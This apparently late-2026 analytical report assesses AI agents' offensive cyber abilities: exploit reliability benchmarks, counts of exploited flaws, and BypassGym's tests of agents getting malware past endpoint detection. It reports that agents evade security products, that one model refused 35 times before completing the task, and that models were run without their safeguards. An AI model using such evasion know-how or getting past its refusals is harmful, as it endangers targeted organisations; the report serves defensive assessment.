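Attackers can move part of a live search offline by rehearsing. An intruder who learns which remote-access server the pump company uses can install the same product and practise on it for a week. Heelan counts getting in through an exploit as a live task, but attackers can do most of the work beforehand if the software is available to anyone. The system that Google found does much of this work offline. Otto says its agents compare widely used programs before and after each patch, infer what the vendor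 fixed, and draft an exploit from that, all without contacting a victim.

Rehearsal helps by reducing the number of actions an agent must take on the live network. If each action carries a 1% risk of detection, an agent that needs 20 live actions instead of 100 goes undetected 82% of the time instead of 37%. Attackers can also practise against commercial detection products, but not against the particular people who read the alerts. They can't buy a copy of the pump company, with its cryptic server names, carelessly shared passwords and nine IT staff. Rehearsal therefore helps much more in the early phases of an intrusion than in the later ones.

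Some failed attempts on live systems also do the attacker no harm. Machines on the public internet receive hostile traffic all the time, so one more failed attempt attracts little attention. Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard of exploitation data, shows that in the first week of September 2026 attackers were still trying to break into honeypots (bait machines that record attacks) through a flaw published in 2017. A failed exploit against a website belongs near the top of the table, at 1% or below.

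An intruder's risk of being noticed inside a network depends on the action. It is almost nil when the intruder reads a shared folder that every employee can open, and higher when they guess at an administrator's password. Being noticed also doesn't always end an intrusion. In the CISA exercise, one organisation's security team never reacted, so the authorised attackers were effectively working in an unmonitored network. Heelan's description fits a monitored network whose staff act on alerts, but it fits many real companies less well.

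Developers could also train agents to be cautious by running them on simulated networks and penalising each alert, until they favour quiet actions over noisy ones. The AISI range from April did not penalise alerts, so its result does not show how careful a model could become with such training. Inside a real network, an agent trained this way would still lack a good way to check whether it had been detected. If it saw no response, the defenders might not have noticed it, or they might be watching to see where it went next. The agent would have to rely on the victim's network being similar to the ones it trained on.

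Live tasks differ more in how well they meet the verifier condition than Heelan's essay suggests. When an agent tries to move to another machine, it finds out at once whether the login worked. The agents on the Zero Energy range had an equally clear goal, which was to recover an administrator's credential. An agent trying to steal the right drawings has no such check, because nothing in the network shows an outsider which revision is current. An agent trying to stay hidden gets a clear signal only when it loses access. This suggests that agents should improve fastest at lateral movement and slowest at staying hidden for long periods, so practitioners' forecasts could differ by several years depending on whether they mean case 2 or case 4.

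### Site reliability engineers as an early sign

Heelan does not think live search will stop agents permanently. He argues that if developers can build models that automate programming and run production systems, it would be odd if the same models could not do these hacking tasks.

Heelan compares intruders to site reliability engineers, who keep a company's live services running. These engineers work on unfamiliar faults in complicated networks, and they can't try every solution because some actions do permanent damage. Deleting the production database would end an engineer's search for a fix, just as setting off an alert would end an intruder's search. Heelan therefore proposed that if companies succeed in selling agents that do this job, and the agents run on general-purpose models from the leading labs, this would be an early sign that attackers can probably use those models inside a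 victim's network. The models have to be general-purpose because the success of a specialised system that only one company owns would be little evidence of what attackers can get.

In January 2026, Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated the job, and he took this as a hint that work inside networks was not yet automated either. That was eleven months ago, too long ago to assume it still holds. A vendor's announcement would not be enough to show that the job is now fully automated. That would require customers to let the agent change production systems without an engineer approving the changes.

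Treating reliability work as a sign of intrusion skill could also mislead in both directions. A reliability agent has permission to be on the system. It can read the documentation, ask colleagues and restore a backup, and nobody is trying to catch it. Success at that job would show that an agent can handle irreversible actions, but not that it can avoid detection.

However, companies have much stricter standards for agents than criminals do. No company would keep an agent that wrecked its systems in one job out of 20, while an extortion gang would gladly use one that got thrown out of one network in three. Customers may also keep an engineer in charge because they don't trust an agent to work alone. The Reformed Analyst described a similar reluctance among security teams, who wanted a person to confirm each automatic fix even when the tools were largely helpful. Attackers could therefore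 have usable agents well before anyone sells a replacement for the engineers, so someone waiting for Heelan's sign would get the warning late.

### What the counts of exploited flaws add

If a shortage of known flaws had been holding attackers back, the large number of flaws AI found in 2026 should have led to a similarly large increase in exploitation. The figures provide a rough test of this.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly catalogued flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says AI-assisted searching finds most of the flaws now appearing. The company says the share that attackers exploit is stable at about 1.4 percent.

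Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit holds steady, defenders face twice as many exploited flaws when the total doubles. At 1.4 percent, 48,150 flaws would include about 670 exploited ones, and 100,222 would include about 1,400.

The actual rise looks smaller because the share in 2025 was higher. VulnCheck's *2026 Exploit Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 884 additions to its list of exploited flaws in 2025, about 1.8 percent of that year's total. By mid-November 2026, the list had gained 1,363, already 54 percent more than in all of 2025. At the same pace, the full-year figure would be about 78 percent higher than in 2025.

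Cisco's threat research unit, Talos, and Google also publish comparable counts. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports Talos's comparison, which uses CISA's list of exploited flaws. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's monthly averages.

| Count | 2025 | 2026 | Change | Reported by |
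|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogued flaws (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | +103% | Cornelißen |
| Exploited flaws (VulnCheck) | 884 | 1,363 by 13 November | +54% | VulnCheck, Cornelißen |
| Additions to CISA's exploited list | – | – | +37% in a year | Hinton |
| Exploited flaws per month (Google) | 10.5 | 18, January to August | +71% | Woollacott |
| Exploited zero-days per month (Google) | 8 | 11, January to August | +38% | Woollacott |

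Every count of exploitation has risen, but more slowly than the number of catalogued flaws. Talos's explanation, which is similar to Jericho's, is that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and they use the same ones against many organisations. Microsoft's October patches covered 1,415 flaws by Talos's count, and attackers had already exploited one of them. More than a third of the flaws that attackers are now exploiting date from 2025 or earlier.

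Google's count of 22 exploited zero-days in August is evidence to the contrary. The average of 11 a month includes August, so January to July averaged about 9.4, modestly above the 2025 rate. August alone accounts for more than half of the increase over that rate. It may have been the start of a steep climb, or one busy month in which several campaigns were discovered together.

VulnCheck's figures are also hard to reconcile. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted only 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10 percent more than in the previous six months. The number exploited within a month of publication, about 200, had barely changed since 2024. For the total to reach 1,363 by mid-November, the monthly rate would have had to more than double. Either exploitation accelerated sharply in the summer and autumn, or the two totals count slightly different things.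 The half-year figures favour the sceptics, but they would be out of date if exploitation did accelerate.

Evidence of exploitation also arrives late, often months after the flaw becomes public, so the 2026 totals will grow. The percentages are even less reliable. Zero Day Clock does not calculate exploited flaws as a share of catalogued ones, because many more organisations can now issue catalogue numbers, which raises the number of catalogued flaws without raising the risk. Its honeypots have also recorded attacks on only a quarter of the flaws known to be exploited, and on only 2 percent of those in operating systems.

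Of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, attackers had exploited two. This count is easy to misread because it covers only flaws that a defender's model found and reported. A criminal whose agent found a zero-day would not report it, so the flaws most relevant to AI-run intrusions can't appear in the sample.

Above all, each count records distinct flaws. A flaw adds one to the total whether attackers used it on one company or ten thousand, and whether a person or an agent was in control. The counts leave out what the intruder did next. Garrity describes some of this activity on VulnCheck's own bait machines, which run real vulnerable software. Attackers who got in through flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, collected passwords, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to move to other machines, but the annual total counts all of this as two flaws.

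## How reliably AI-written exploits work on hardened targets

Exploit reliability is the chance that an exploit works on a real target on the first try, without a crash that reveals the attack. It matters to whether an agent could break into the pump company, because an agent that fails once on the company's remote-access server may not get another try. Counts of exploited flaws leave out failed exploits, so they don't measure reliability. Few published tests of AI models measure it either. Most measure something easier, and news reports tend to conflate the different results.

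Triggering a flaw usually means sending a program an input that crashes it, which proves that the flaw exists. Controlling the program takes much more skill, because the input has to make it follow the attacker's instructions. Tests normally record a success if the model manages this once, however many attempts failed first. An intruder may have to succeed on the first try, without being able to see the machine's exact software version, settings, other running programs or memory layout.

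In one recent test, AI models crashed fully patched software far more often than they took control of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks dated 1 September, describes the test, which covered 228 open-source projects. The model looked for flaws through about 830 entry points, with no hints about the flaws. It caused at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, but earned the top grade, for taking over the program's flow of execution, on only 17 targets. Two earlier models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, had similar crash rates (80.0% and 79.4%) but earned the top grade only 13 times and 4 times, a difference that crash rates alone would not show. Some of the flaws may not let anyone take control, so 17 is not a fair measure of the model's skill.

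### What protections do to the odds

Many serious flaws let an attacker corrupt a program's memory, and modern systems have several defences against this.

Memory randomisation puts parts of a program at different addresses each time it starts, so an exploit that depends on a particular address may have to rely on a guess. With 256 equally likely positions (real systems often have far more), one guess succeeds about 0.4% of the time, and a wrong guess will probably crash the program. An agent practising on its own copy can keep guessing until it succeeds. A careless tester would then record a working exploit, even though it would fail on almost every victim. Good exploit developers avoid the need to guess, but this takes more work and sometimes a second flaw.

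Control-flow protection restricts a program to moving between parts of its code in ways its developers intended. This makes some flaws useless to an attacker and means others take more steps to exploit. It has less effect on reliability once the attacker has found steps that work, because the same steps may work every time.

Browsers run web pages inside a sandbox, which confines a program so that someone who takes control of it still can't reach much else. An attacker who controls a page needs a second exploit to reach the rest of the laptop. If each exploit works 80% of the time, the pair works 64% of the time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists several flaws the model found that could help an attacker escape the sandbox, and notes that an attacker would have to combine them with other exploits to compromise the whole browser.

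A crash can alert defenders because many systems record it. Monitoring software may pass the record on, and some programs automatically send a crash report to their developer. An analyst may find the attacker's input in the record. The attacker may then lose access to one victim if the exploit used an n-day, whereas discovery of a zero-day lets the vendor fix the flaw for everyone. Many crash records go unread, though, because programs also crash all the time for innocent reasons.

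These defences do nothing against flaws that don't involve memory. If a web application's code doesn't check who is logged in, the check will be missing on every request. Exploits for such flaws therefore tend to be reliable as long as the victim runs the affected version. Many flaws on neglected websites are of this kind.

### Forty exploits for a small interpreter

Heelan built some of this uncertainty into the experiment behind his January 2026 forecast. He gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, with no public exploit to copy. He set six scenarios with different protections, goals and restrictions. Some restrictions stopped the agents from assuming a known starting memory layout or writing fixed memory positions into the exploit. An exploit that meets those conditions is more likely to work on an unfamiliar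 machine than one tuned to a single computer.

Heelan gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 per run with Opus 4.5. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits and solved most of the challenges in less than an hour. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, and Opus 4.5 solved four.

In the hardest task, GPT-5.2 had to write a given text to a given file with memory randomisation, control-flow protection and a sandbox all switched on. Heelan had also removed every function that the interpreter would normally use to reach files or the operating system. The successful run took just over three hours, used 50 million tokens and cost about $50. Heelan was running four agents in parallel, so the true cost was closer to $150.

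Heelan cautioned that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times less complex. He thought models would probably solve the bigger problems too, but said nobody could be sure without using the tokens to test it. He also noted that the agents used known gaps in how the protections work in practice, as human exploit developers do, and didn't find a new, general way to break any protection. This offers defenders only limited comfort, because attackers can keep using the known gaps until they are closed.

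The experiment also leaves open how often each of the 40 exploits would work on a machine that the agents had never touched.

An attempt on a real browser engine three months later suggests how much the first caveat matters. The security company Hacktron described it in *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026). The target was a copy of Chrome, nine major versions out of date, inside the chat program Discord. Claude Opus needed a week, 2.3 billion tokens and $2,283, which is about 15 times the full cost of Heelan's hardest task. It wasn't autonomous, because a person spent about 20 hours getting it out of dead ends. Hacktron asked whether the next model would still need that help.

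### What the browser benchmarks allowed

Anthropic released its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations in April 2026. The company said that the previous model, Opus 4.6, had a success rate near zero at writing exploits without help, but that engineers with no security training had asked Mythos Preview to write an exploit overnight and had a working one in the morning.

Three benchmarks show how much AI models have improved at writing exploits. For all three, Anthropic ran its models without the safeguards that normally block such requests. The targets' own protections differ from one benchmark to the next.

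The first test uses flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla has since fixed. The model gets 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 found, and has to turn a crash into an exploit that copies a secret file. The model attacks only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the browser's process sandbox or other outer defences. Anthropic runs five trials for each group, or 250 in all. Opus 4.6 produced a full exploit in 0.8% of trials and Mythos Preview in 72.4%, part of what Anthropic (2026) called a "striking leap". Mythos 5 reached 88.4% in June, and Mythos 5.1 reached 98.0% in September.

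Mythos 5.1's 98% score doesn't mean it can exploit 98% of Firefox flaws. Each trial starts the model on a different group of crashes, but part of the task is to choose the most promising one, so a few easy flaws could account for most of the successes. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can take control of the engine, which the sandbox still separates from the laptop.

ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, is a stricter test that uses 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with memory randomisation and V8's internal sandbox switched on. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. Automatic checks award up to 16 points for progress from reaching the flaw to fully controlling the V8 process, which in a browser is like taking over a tab. To earn the higher points, an exploit has to work on several random arrangements of memory,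 so guessing an address correctly once isn't enough.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws. It had six runs at each flaw, and in three of those runs the software could prompt it to continue if it stopped early. The only other model on the public scoreboard to gain full control did so with two flaws, using its developer's private harness. CyberScoop reports average scores of about 5 out of 16 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and close to 10 for Mythos Preview.

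Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 ten runs per flaw, half of them with the extra prompting. It averaged 11.80 points without the extra prompting and 12.61 with it, and gained full control in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. Because each flaw had only ten runs, these successes must come from at least 23 flaws. The 222 is a count of runs, so it can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 21, which is a count of flaws. Mythos Preview can't have succeeded in more than 51% of its runs, and the true figure was probably lower, since reaching 51% would require it to succeed in every run on all 21 flaws.

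ExploitGym covers more software, with 898 past flaws in V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and many other programs. In the standard test, the protections are off and the agent has two hours. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, and Opus 4.6 on 15. Mythos Preview's total rises to 226 if the count includes cases where it took control through a different flaw from the one it was given. The paper *ExploitGym* reports that success rates remained "non-trivial" with widely used defences switched on. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on a slightly smaller version of the test, with time limits of two and six hours.

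| Test | Protections on the target | Tries allowed | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Process sandbox and other outer defences off | 5 trials for each of 50 crash groups | 72.4% of trials | 98.0% of trials |
| ExploitBench | On, including V8's internal sandbox | 6 runs per flaw, later 10, of up to 300 turns | Full control with 21 of 41 flaws | Full control in 222 of 410 runs |
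| ExploitGym | Off in the Mythos Preview test | 2 hours per flaw | 157 of 898 flaws | Better than Mythos 5 |

A "try" in this table allows much more trial and error than an attack on a victim would. During one ExploitBench run, an agent can test its exploit, crash V8, work out what went wrong and test again, for up to 300 turns. The 54% is therefore the chance that a long offline session produces an exploit, not the chance that the exploit then works on someone else's machine. A better test of reliability would run each finished exploit once on a machine that the agent has never seen and count the crashes.

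One of the vulnerabilities in ExploitBench provides some direct evidence on reliability. The publicly known exploits for it worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that works almost every time. Cheng and colleagues point out that such stability often matters in practice because an attacker may get just one attempt. Lee and the writer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed the plan that Mythos Preview used, but "quickly dismissed" it because it was so complex. This is only one example, which the benchmark's creators chose because it was impressive, but it shows that a model can sometimes write a more reliable exploit than experts have.

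### Was the jump real?

Some sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do, since GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several tests and its release hadn't led to a catastrophe. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in June. It combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

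The sceptics were right that the early version of Mythos Preview used in some of the comparisons was close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version. Several of the older tests were also so easy for both models that they couldn't show a difference.

Epoch AI found that models had clearly improved at writing exploits, but it was unsure whether they had improved at finding bugs, because Anthropic's programme also sharply increased spending on the search for flaws. It noted the startup AISLE's claim that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This fits the results on the 228 open-source projects, where newer models barely improved at causing crashes but got better at taking control.

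Epoch also accounted for an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that full control is possible through only 60 to 70% of its flaws. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about 27% of those flaws, compared with 17% of the full list.

Progress since April has been steadier. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at skills such as writing exploits. In its September card, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two risk tiers, for models that still depend on people to complete large operations, and said it had "yet to see novel offensive capability". The newest model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla said it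 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's bug-finding results on Firefox. Both results measure how well the model finds flaws, so they provide little evidence about whether exploits have become more reliable.

Most attackers can't use these models' full capabilities. Someone who asks the public version of Mythos 5.1 to write an exploit normally gets a refusal or an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

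### Flaws that nobody has pointed out

The browser benchmarks give the model a crash or a patch that shows roughly where the flaw is. Booz Allen Hamilton withheld that help in part of its study of 18 models. The models had to find flaws without the source code, working from compiled software, which is how most commercial programs are distributed. In the easy version, Booz Allen had planted a flaw in a small section of code. The difficult version used a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large library that real products use.

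Booz Allen tested nine frontier models on a planted flaw and a genuine one, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Nearly every model got the highest possible score on the planted flaw, but all nine scored zero on the genuine one. One model analysed the right component correctly but then labelled it safe. The article calls real-world vulnerability research the clearest limit the study found.

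Booz Allen's account of this result is confusing, because the same paragraph of its report says that Anthropic's frontier models spotted the flaw and that Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web suggests that the zero applies to the scoring and not to every attempt. Either way, the difficult test covers one flaw in one library, too little to show how often models fail at such tasks. Booz Allen has since added results for newer models and revised its rankings. It also expected most of the 18 models to match Mythos within six months.

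In another study that helps explain the gap, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview recent patches and asked it to write exploits for the flaws they fixed. It built working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox patches. It also turned 8 of 21 Windows kernel patches into complete exploit chains that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, even though it had no source code for the kernel. Having only compiled code therefore doesn't stop the model, and the difficulty in Booz Allen's test was probably in searching a large program with no hint of where to look.

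N-days take attackers much less effort to exploit than zero-days, because every patch gives clues about the flaw it fixes. An organisation that patches within hours removes most of that advantage, and an attacker who wants to use an exploit on it needs an undisclosed flaw.

### Payer on protections that only add tedium

Mathias Payer, a software security researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, writes in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* (2026) that AI agents "render tedious mitigations useless".

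Payer notes that some protections only add steps to an attack, and each step takes a specialist hours of dull, error-prone work. Many human attackers give up or choose an easier target. An agent can run its exploit, see where it failed, change it and run it again, and the only expense is computing. Protections that work only by wearing people out therefore lose their value. Payer concludes that exploits will become a cheap commodity and that the current tools favour attackers, although he hopes that the flood of confirmed bug reports will eventually lead to better code.

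Heelan's hardest task supports his view, since several protections together added only about three hours and $50 to the successful run. The stable exploit that Mythos Preview wrote for V8 supports it even more directly. The model carried out a plan that two experts had rejected as too complicated. Extra work on the attacker's own copy of the software can therefore produce a more reliable exploit, so cheap labour also helps with the first attempt on the real target.

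Payer's argument applies to protections that work by making an attack take more effort, and defenders will disagree about which ones those are. It doesn't apply to a sandbox that works as intended, which forces the attacker to find another flaw that may not exist, however patiently they search. Nor does it apply to rewriting a program in a language that prevents memory corruption, which removes many flaws altogether.

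Another reply is that real deployments vary. An agent can perfect an exploit on its own copy of a server, but the victim may have a different version, unusual settings or a security product that changes how memory is arranged. If an exploit runs 100 times on the copy without failing, the attacker can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 3% of the time on identical machines, but those runs don't show how often it fails on machines that differ.

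Uncertainty about which version a target runs can make an exploit much less likely to work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an exploit works 99% of the time on the version it was written for and 10% of the time on any other. If the intruder is 60% sure which version the pump company runs, the chance of success on the first try is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.10, or about 63%.

| Chance that the intruder has the right version | Exploit works 90% of the time on it | Exploit works 99% of the time on it |
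|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 63% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |

A much better exploit adds only five points if the intruder is unsure of the version, while better reconnaissance adds 24 or more. This weakens Payer's conclusion for targeted intrusions, where the attacker's remaining problem may be knowing too little about the target more than the tedium of writing the exploit. Standard products reduce this problem because thousands of companies run the same appliance with the same settings, and some of those appliances reveal their version to anyone who connects.

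### Hundreds of exploits for two PHP flaws

Hundreds of purported exploits followed the PHP patches of 21 October 2026, but most didn't work. Otto reports that Google thinks AI probably wrote them.

The typical exploit that someone produces with an AI tool and posts online apparently doesn't work, which is a useful correction to the benchmark scores. But people can post exploits without testing them. Some want attention, and a model will often produce something that looks like an exploit whether or not it has found a way to control the program. In Heelan's experiment and on ExploitBench, an automatic check discarded such failures.

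A capable attacker would run the same check and has no reason to publish an exploit that passes, so the public collection probably makes AI look less capable than it is in the hands of a careful attacker. An attacker also needs only one working exploit, so the number that work matters more than the total. If there were 300 exploits and 95% of them failed, 15 would still work.

Broken exploits still affect both attackers and defenders. Unskilled attackers who copy one and run it against many websites will alert some of the owners without getting in. Defenders have to work out which of several hundred files describe a real danger when they should be installing the patch. The attackers that Google described in November didn't depend on public exploits, because their system writes its own.

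### How much each case depends on the first try

In opportunistic attacks on many websites (case 1), reliability hardly matters, because the attacker can move on to the next site if an exploit fails. Many of the flaws don't involve memory corruption, so the protections that are hardest to bypass don't apply. These attackers are limited by how quickly site owners install patches.

A small, unmonitored network (case 2) is nearly as forgiving, and often contains equipment with few modern protections. Heelan was "almost certain" that an agent built on the models of January 2026 could produce working exploits from the firmware (built-in software) of a huge number of routers and internet cameras in less than a week of work. His prediction doesn't depend on the progress Anthropic has measured since then.

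At a monitored organisation (case 3), a failed exploit could end the intrusion, but the agent could use a stolen password instead, which wouldn't crash a server. An agent with good judgement would save exploits for targets where it knows the software version and has rehearsed the attack. The scores of Mythos 5.1 suggest that such an agent could often prepare a working exploit for common software. The evidence on exploits is therefore no longer a strong reason to expect case 3 to be years away. The agent's limited knowledge of the network and people's responses to its mistakes are better reasons for doubt.

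Exploit reliability matters most for a long, covert stay in a hardened organisation (case 4). Fast patching leaves the intruder dependent on zero-days, and on current browsers and operating systems one zero-day is often not enough. The intruder may also need exploits repeatedly, as updates and replacement laptops cut off access, and a single failure could reveal both the intruder and the flaw. An exploit that works 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of working ten times in a row, while one that works 99% of the time has about a 90% chance. No benchmark that Anthropic reports could distinguish these two exploits.

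## Whether AI agents can evade endpoint detection and the people behind it

At a monitored company, an intruder who gets onto a machine with an exploit or a stolen password will probably find endpoint detection and response (EDR) running on it. Some practitioners say AI agents can already get past EDR. Others say agents are so noisy that defenders are bound to catch them. Both can be right, because an intruder who runs one program undetected on a protected machine still has much more activity to hide.

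### From a recorded event to a disconnected laptop

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on each laptop and server logs what programs do, such as which files they change and which other machines they contact. If the activity closely matches an attack, the software automatically removes the file or stops the program. If the activity is only suspicious, the software sends an alert to a central console. An analyst, who may work for the company or for an outside monitoring service, reads the alert and decides whether it is real. If it is, somebody has to respond, for example by disconnecting the laptop, disabling the stolen account and looking for other ways in that the intruder has set up.

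Endpoint detection can fail at any stage. A machine without the software records nothing, and according to Sophos' *Stopping real-world attacks* (2026), missing records prevent organisations from seeing early warning signs. Vendors have to be careful with automatic blocking, because customers won't keep a product that blocks legitimate software such as a payroll program. The analyst who reviews the alerts may be asleep or overwhelmed by false alarms.

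Software makes more of these decisions in newer products. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) write that the leading commercial products used to follow rules set by the customer, but now include AI components that act alongside those rules and increasingly replace them. This could speed up the response, but it means even the customer can't see how the product makes its decisions.

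Much of the dispute comes from confusing "not blocked" with "not detected". Suppose the EDR detects the intruder's program on the purchasing laptop at the pump company on a Friday evening but doesn't block it, and nobody reads the alert until Monday. An extortion gang might not care, because it could lock the company's files on Saturday. A spy who wants to stay until March has a serious problem, because the operation can still end when someone reads the alert.

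### What BypassGym measured

The best recent evidence on blocking comes from *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which tested five lightweight AI models against six endpoint security products in September 2026. In each run, an agent received one of three ready-made programs that give an outsider remote control of a Windows machine, and had to get it running despite the security product. The study ran each of the 90 combinations of model, product and program once.

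When the researchers ran the three programs unmodified against all six products, the products stopped 15 of the 18 attempts. An agent therefore had to change how the program ran. It first checked its work on a machine without EDR, where it could make repairs, and then submitted it to a machine with the real product installed. If the work failed there, the agent learned which checks it had failed and could try again, for up to ten rounds.

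A run succeeded if the program kept running for about 80 seconds and the remote controller could use it to run a command and copy a file in each direction. Alerts did not count against the agent. Yuan and colleagues explain that the products don't report all their alerts consistently, and argue that a real attacker may not care about alerts as long as the program works. That is reasonable for an attacker in a hurry, but it means a run would still count as a success if the product raised an urgent alert after five seconds and stopped nothing.

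The agents succeeded in 71 of the 90 runs, or 78.9%. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash did best, with 17 of 18, and Qwen3.7 Plus did worst, with 10 of 18. Results varied even more between security products. Bitdefender let through 5 of 15 attempts, while Microsoft's Defender Antivirus let through all 15. Automatic blocking alone is therefore a weak barrier against even a cheap model, at least for the first minute or so.

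Yuan and colleagues gave the agents a library of publicly known methods, including some complete projects that the agents could adapt. Without the library, DeepSeek's successes fell from 17 to 13 out of 18, and those of another model, GLM-5.3 Flash, fell from 15 to 9. Yuan and colleagues concluded that neither model could consistently invent the missing methods. This offers defenders only limited reassurance, because a criminal can collect the same public material once and reuse it.

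The models' own safeguards rarely stopped the agents. Agents refused to continue in only four of the 90 runs, and in one of those GLM-5.3 Flash refused 35 times and then succeeded. According to the October update of Booz Allen's index of attack capabilities (2026), this model can run on a user's own computer, where no provider monitors its use. Instructions to be stealthy do trigger some refusals. Booz Allen found that OpenAI's general model declined a task that called for stealth, while a version tuned for security work accepted the same task and carried it out.

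### What an attacker gains by owning a copy

Yuan and colleagues also tested how much feedback on failed attempts helps agents, using DeepSeek and GLM. With only one submission to the real product, each model succeeded in 14 of 18 runs. Both stayed at 14 when they could retry but received only "pass" or "fail" as feedback. When the feedback listed the checks they had failed, GLM reached 15 and DeepSeek 17. Chance could account for some of this improvement, since each model had only 18 runs per condition.

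An attacker who buys or steals a copy of the victim's security product can get this feedback in private and do part of the work offline, discarding programs that fail and using only one that has already passed. An attacker without a copy would have to make the first attempt on the victim's machine. The agent's first submission to the real product passed in 58 of the 90 runs (64%). At that rate, more than a third of first attempts would fail and might raise an alert.

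Vendors update their products, so a program that evades detection may later stop working. The researchers reran all 71 successful programs one to four weeks later, after giving each product a day to update, and 62 still worked. On these figures, an attacker who rehearses and then waits a few weeks fails 13% of the time, compared with 36% for one who doesn't rehearse. Rehearsing helps mainly by showing the attacker which program to use, and less by making the agent better at writing programs.

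The 13% would probably be higher against a real company, whose settings may differ from those on the attacker's copy. The AI components that Prinos and Brush describe may also make a product's decisions harder to predict from tests on that copy. And a copy connected to the internet may send the vendor samples of what it scans. That might partly explain why only 8 of 13 programs still got past Kaspersky's product in the rerun. But Bitdefender, the hardest product to evade at first, didn't catch any of the five programs that had evaded it.

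### The 8% result from 2025

In a much-quoted earlier test, a small AI model got malicious programs past Microsoft Defender for Endpoint about 8% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*. Kyle Avery of Outflank, a company that makes tools for authorised attackers, trained the model specifically for this task and presented it at the Black Hat conference in August 2025, after the Tom's Hardware report. Core Security's *Training Specialist Models* (2025) gives the model's size as 7 billion parameters. Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks* reports that the work took about three months and that training cost $1,500 to $1,600.

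The 8% and 79% figures measure different things, so they don't show how much AI improved in the year between them. Avery targeted Microsoft's commercial EDR product, while BypassGym used the antivirus that comes with Windows and five other vendors' products. Tom's Hardware also describes Avery's successes as "totally bypassing" the product, which suggests a stricter standard than one that ignores alerts.

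The number of tries also affects the success rate. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts at 8% each, at least one would succeed 57% of the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰), which is not so far below 79%. Comparing the 8% with BypassGym's 64% on the first submission would be fairer, although the different products and the supplied library would still affect the comparison.

The clearest change is that an attack takes less effort. Avery needed three months to train a model for this one job. A year later, inexpensive general-purpose models did a similar job without special training, and DeepSeek's successful runs averaged 16 minutes.

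### One alert may be enough

Sceptics can accept every number in BypassGym and still expect defenders to catch the agent, because starting a program is only one step in an intrusion. The intruder at the pump company then has to look around, find passwords, move to other machines and copy the drawings. Each step may raise an alert, and the company only has to act on one of them.

The argument depends heavily on how often staff act on alerts, because an agent that usually raises at least one can still usually succeed at a company that ignores most of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intrusion takes 50 actions and each has a 4% chance of raising an alert. The chance of raising no alert at all is 0.96⁵⁰, or 13%, so if staff act on every alert, the intruder gets through 13% of the time. If they act on half of the alerts, the intruder gets through 36% of the time, and if they act on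 one in ten, 82% of the time.

Agents tend to be careless if nobody tells them to be quiet. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tested eight models on 14 small hacking tasks, based mostly on mistakes that agents had made in real, authorised testing. The agents solved the task in 68.4% of 771 runs, but solved it discreetly in only 43.8%. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so in only 53.8% of its runs. Agents that solved more tasks weren't necessarily more discreet. GLM 5.2 had the most solutions, but Dawson and Wood classed more than a third of its runs as reckless successes.

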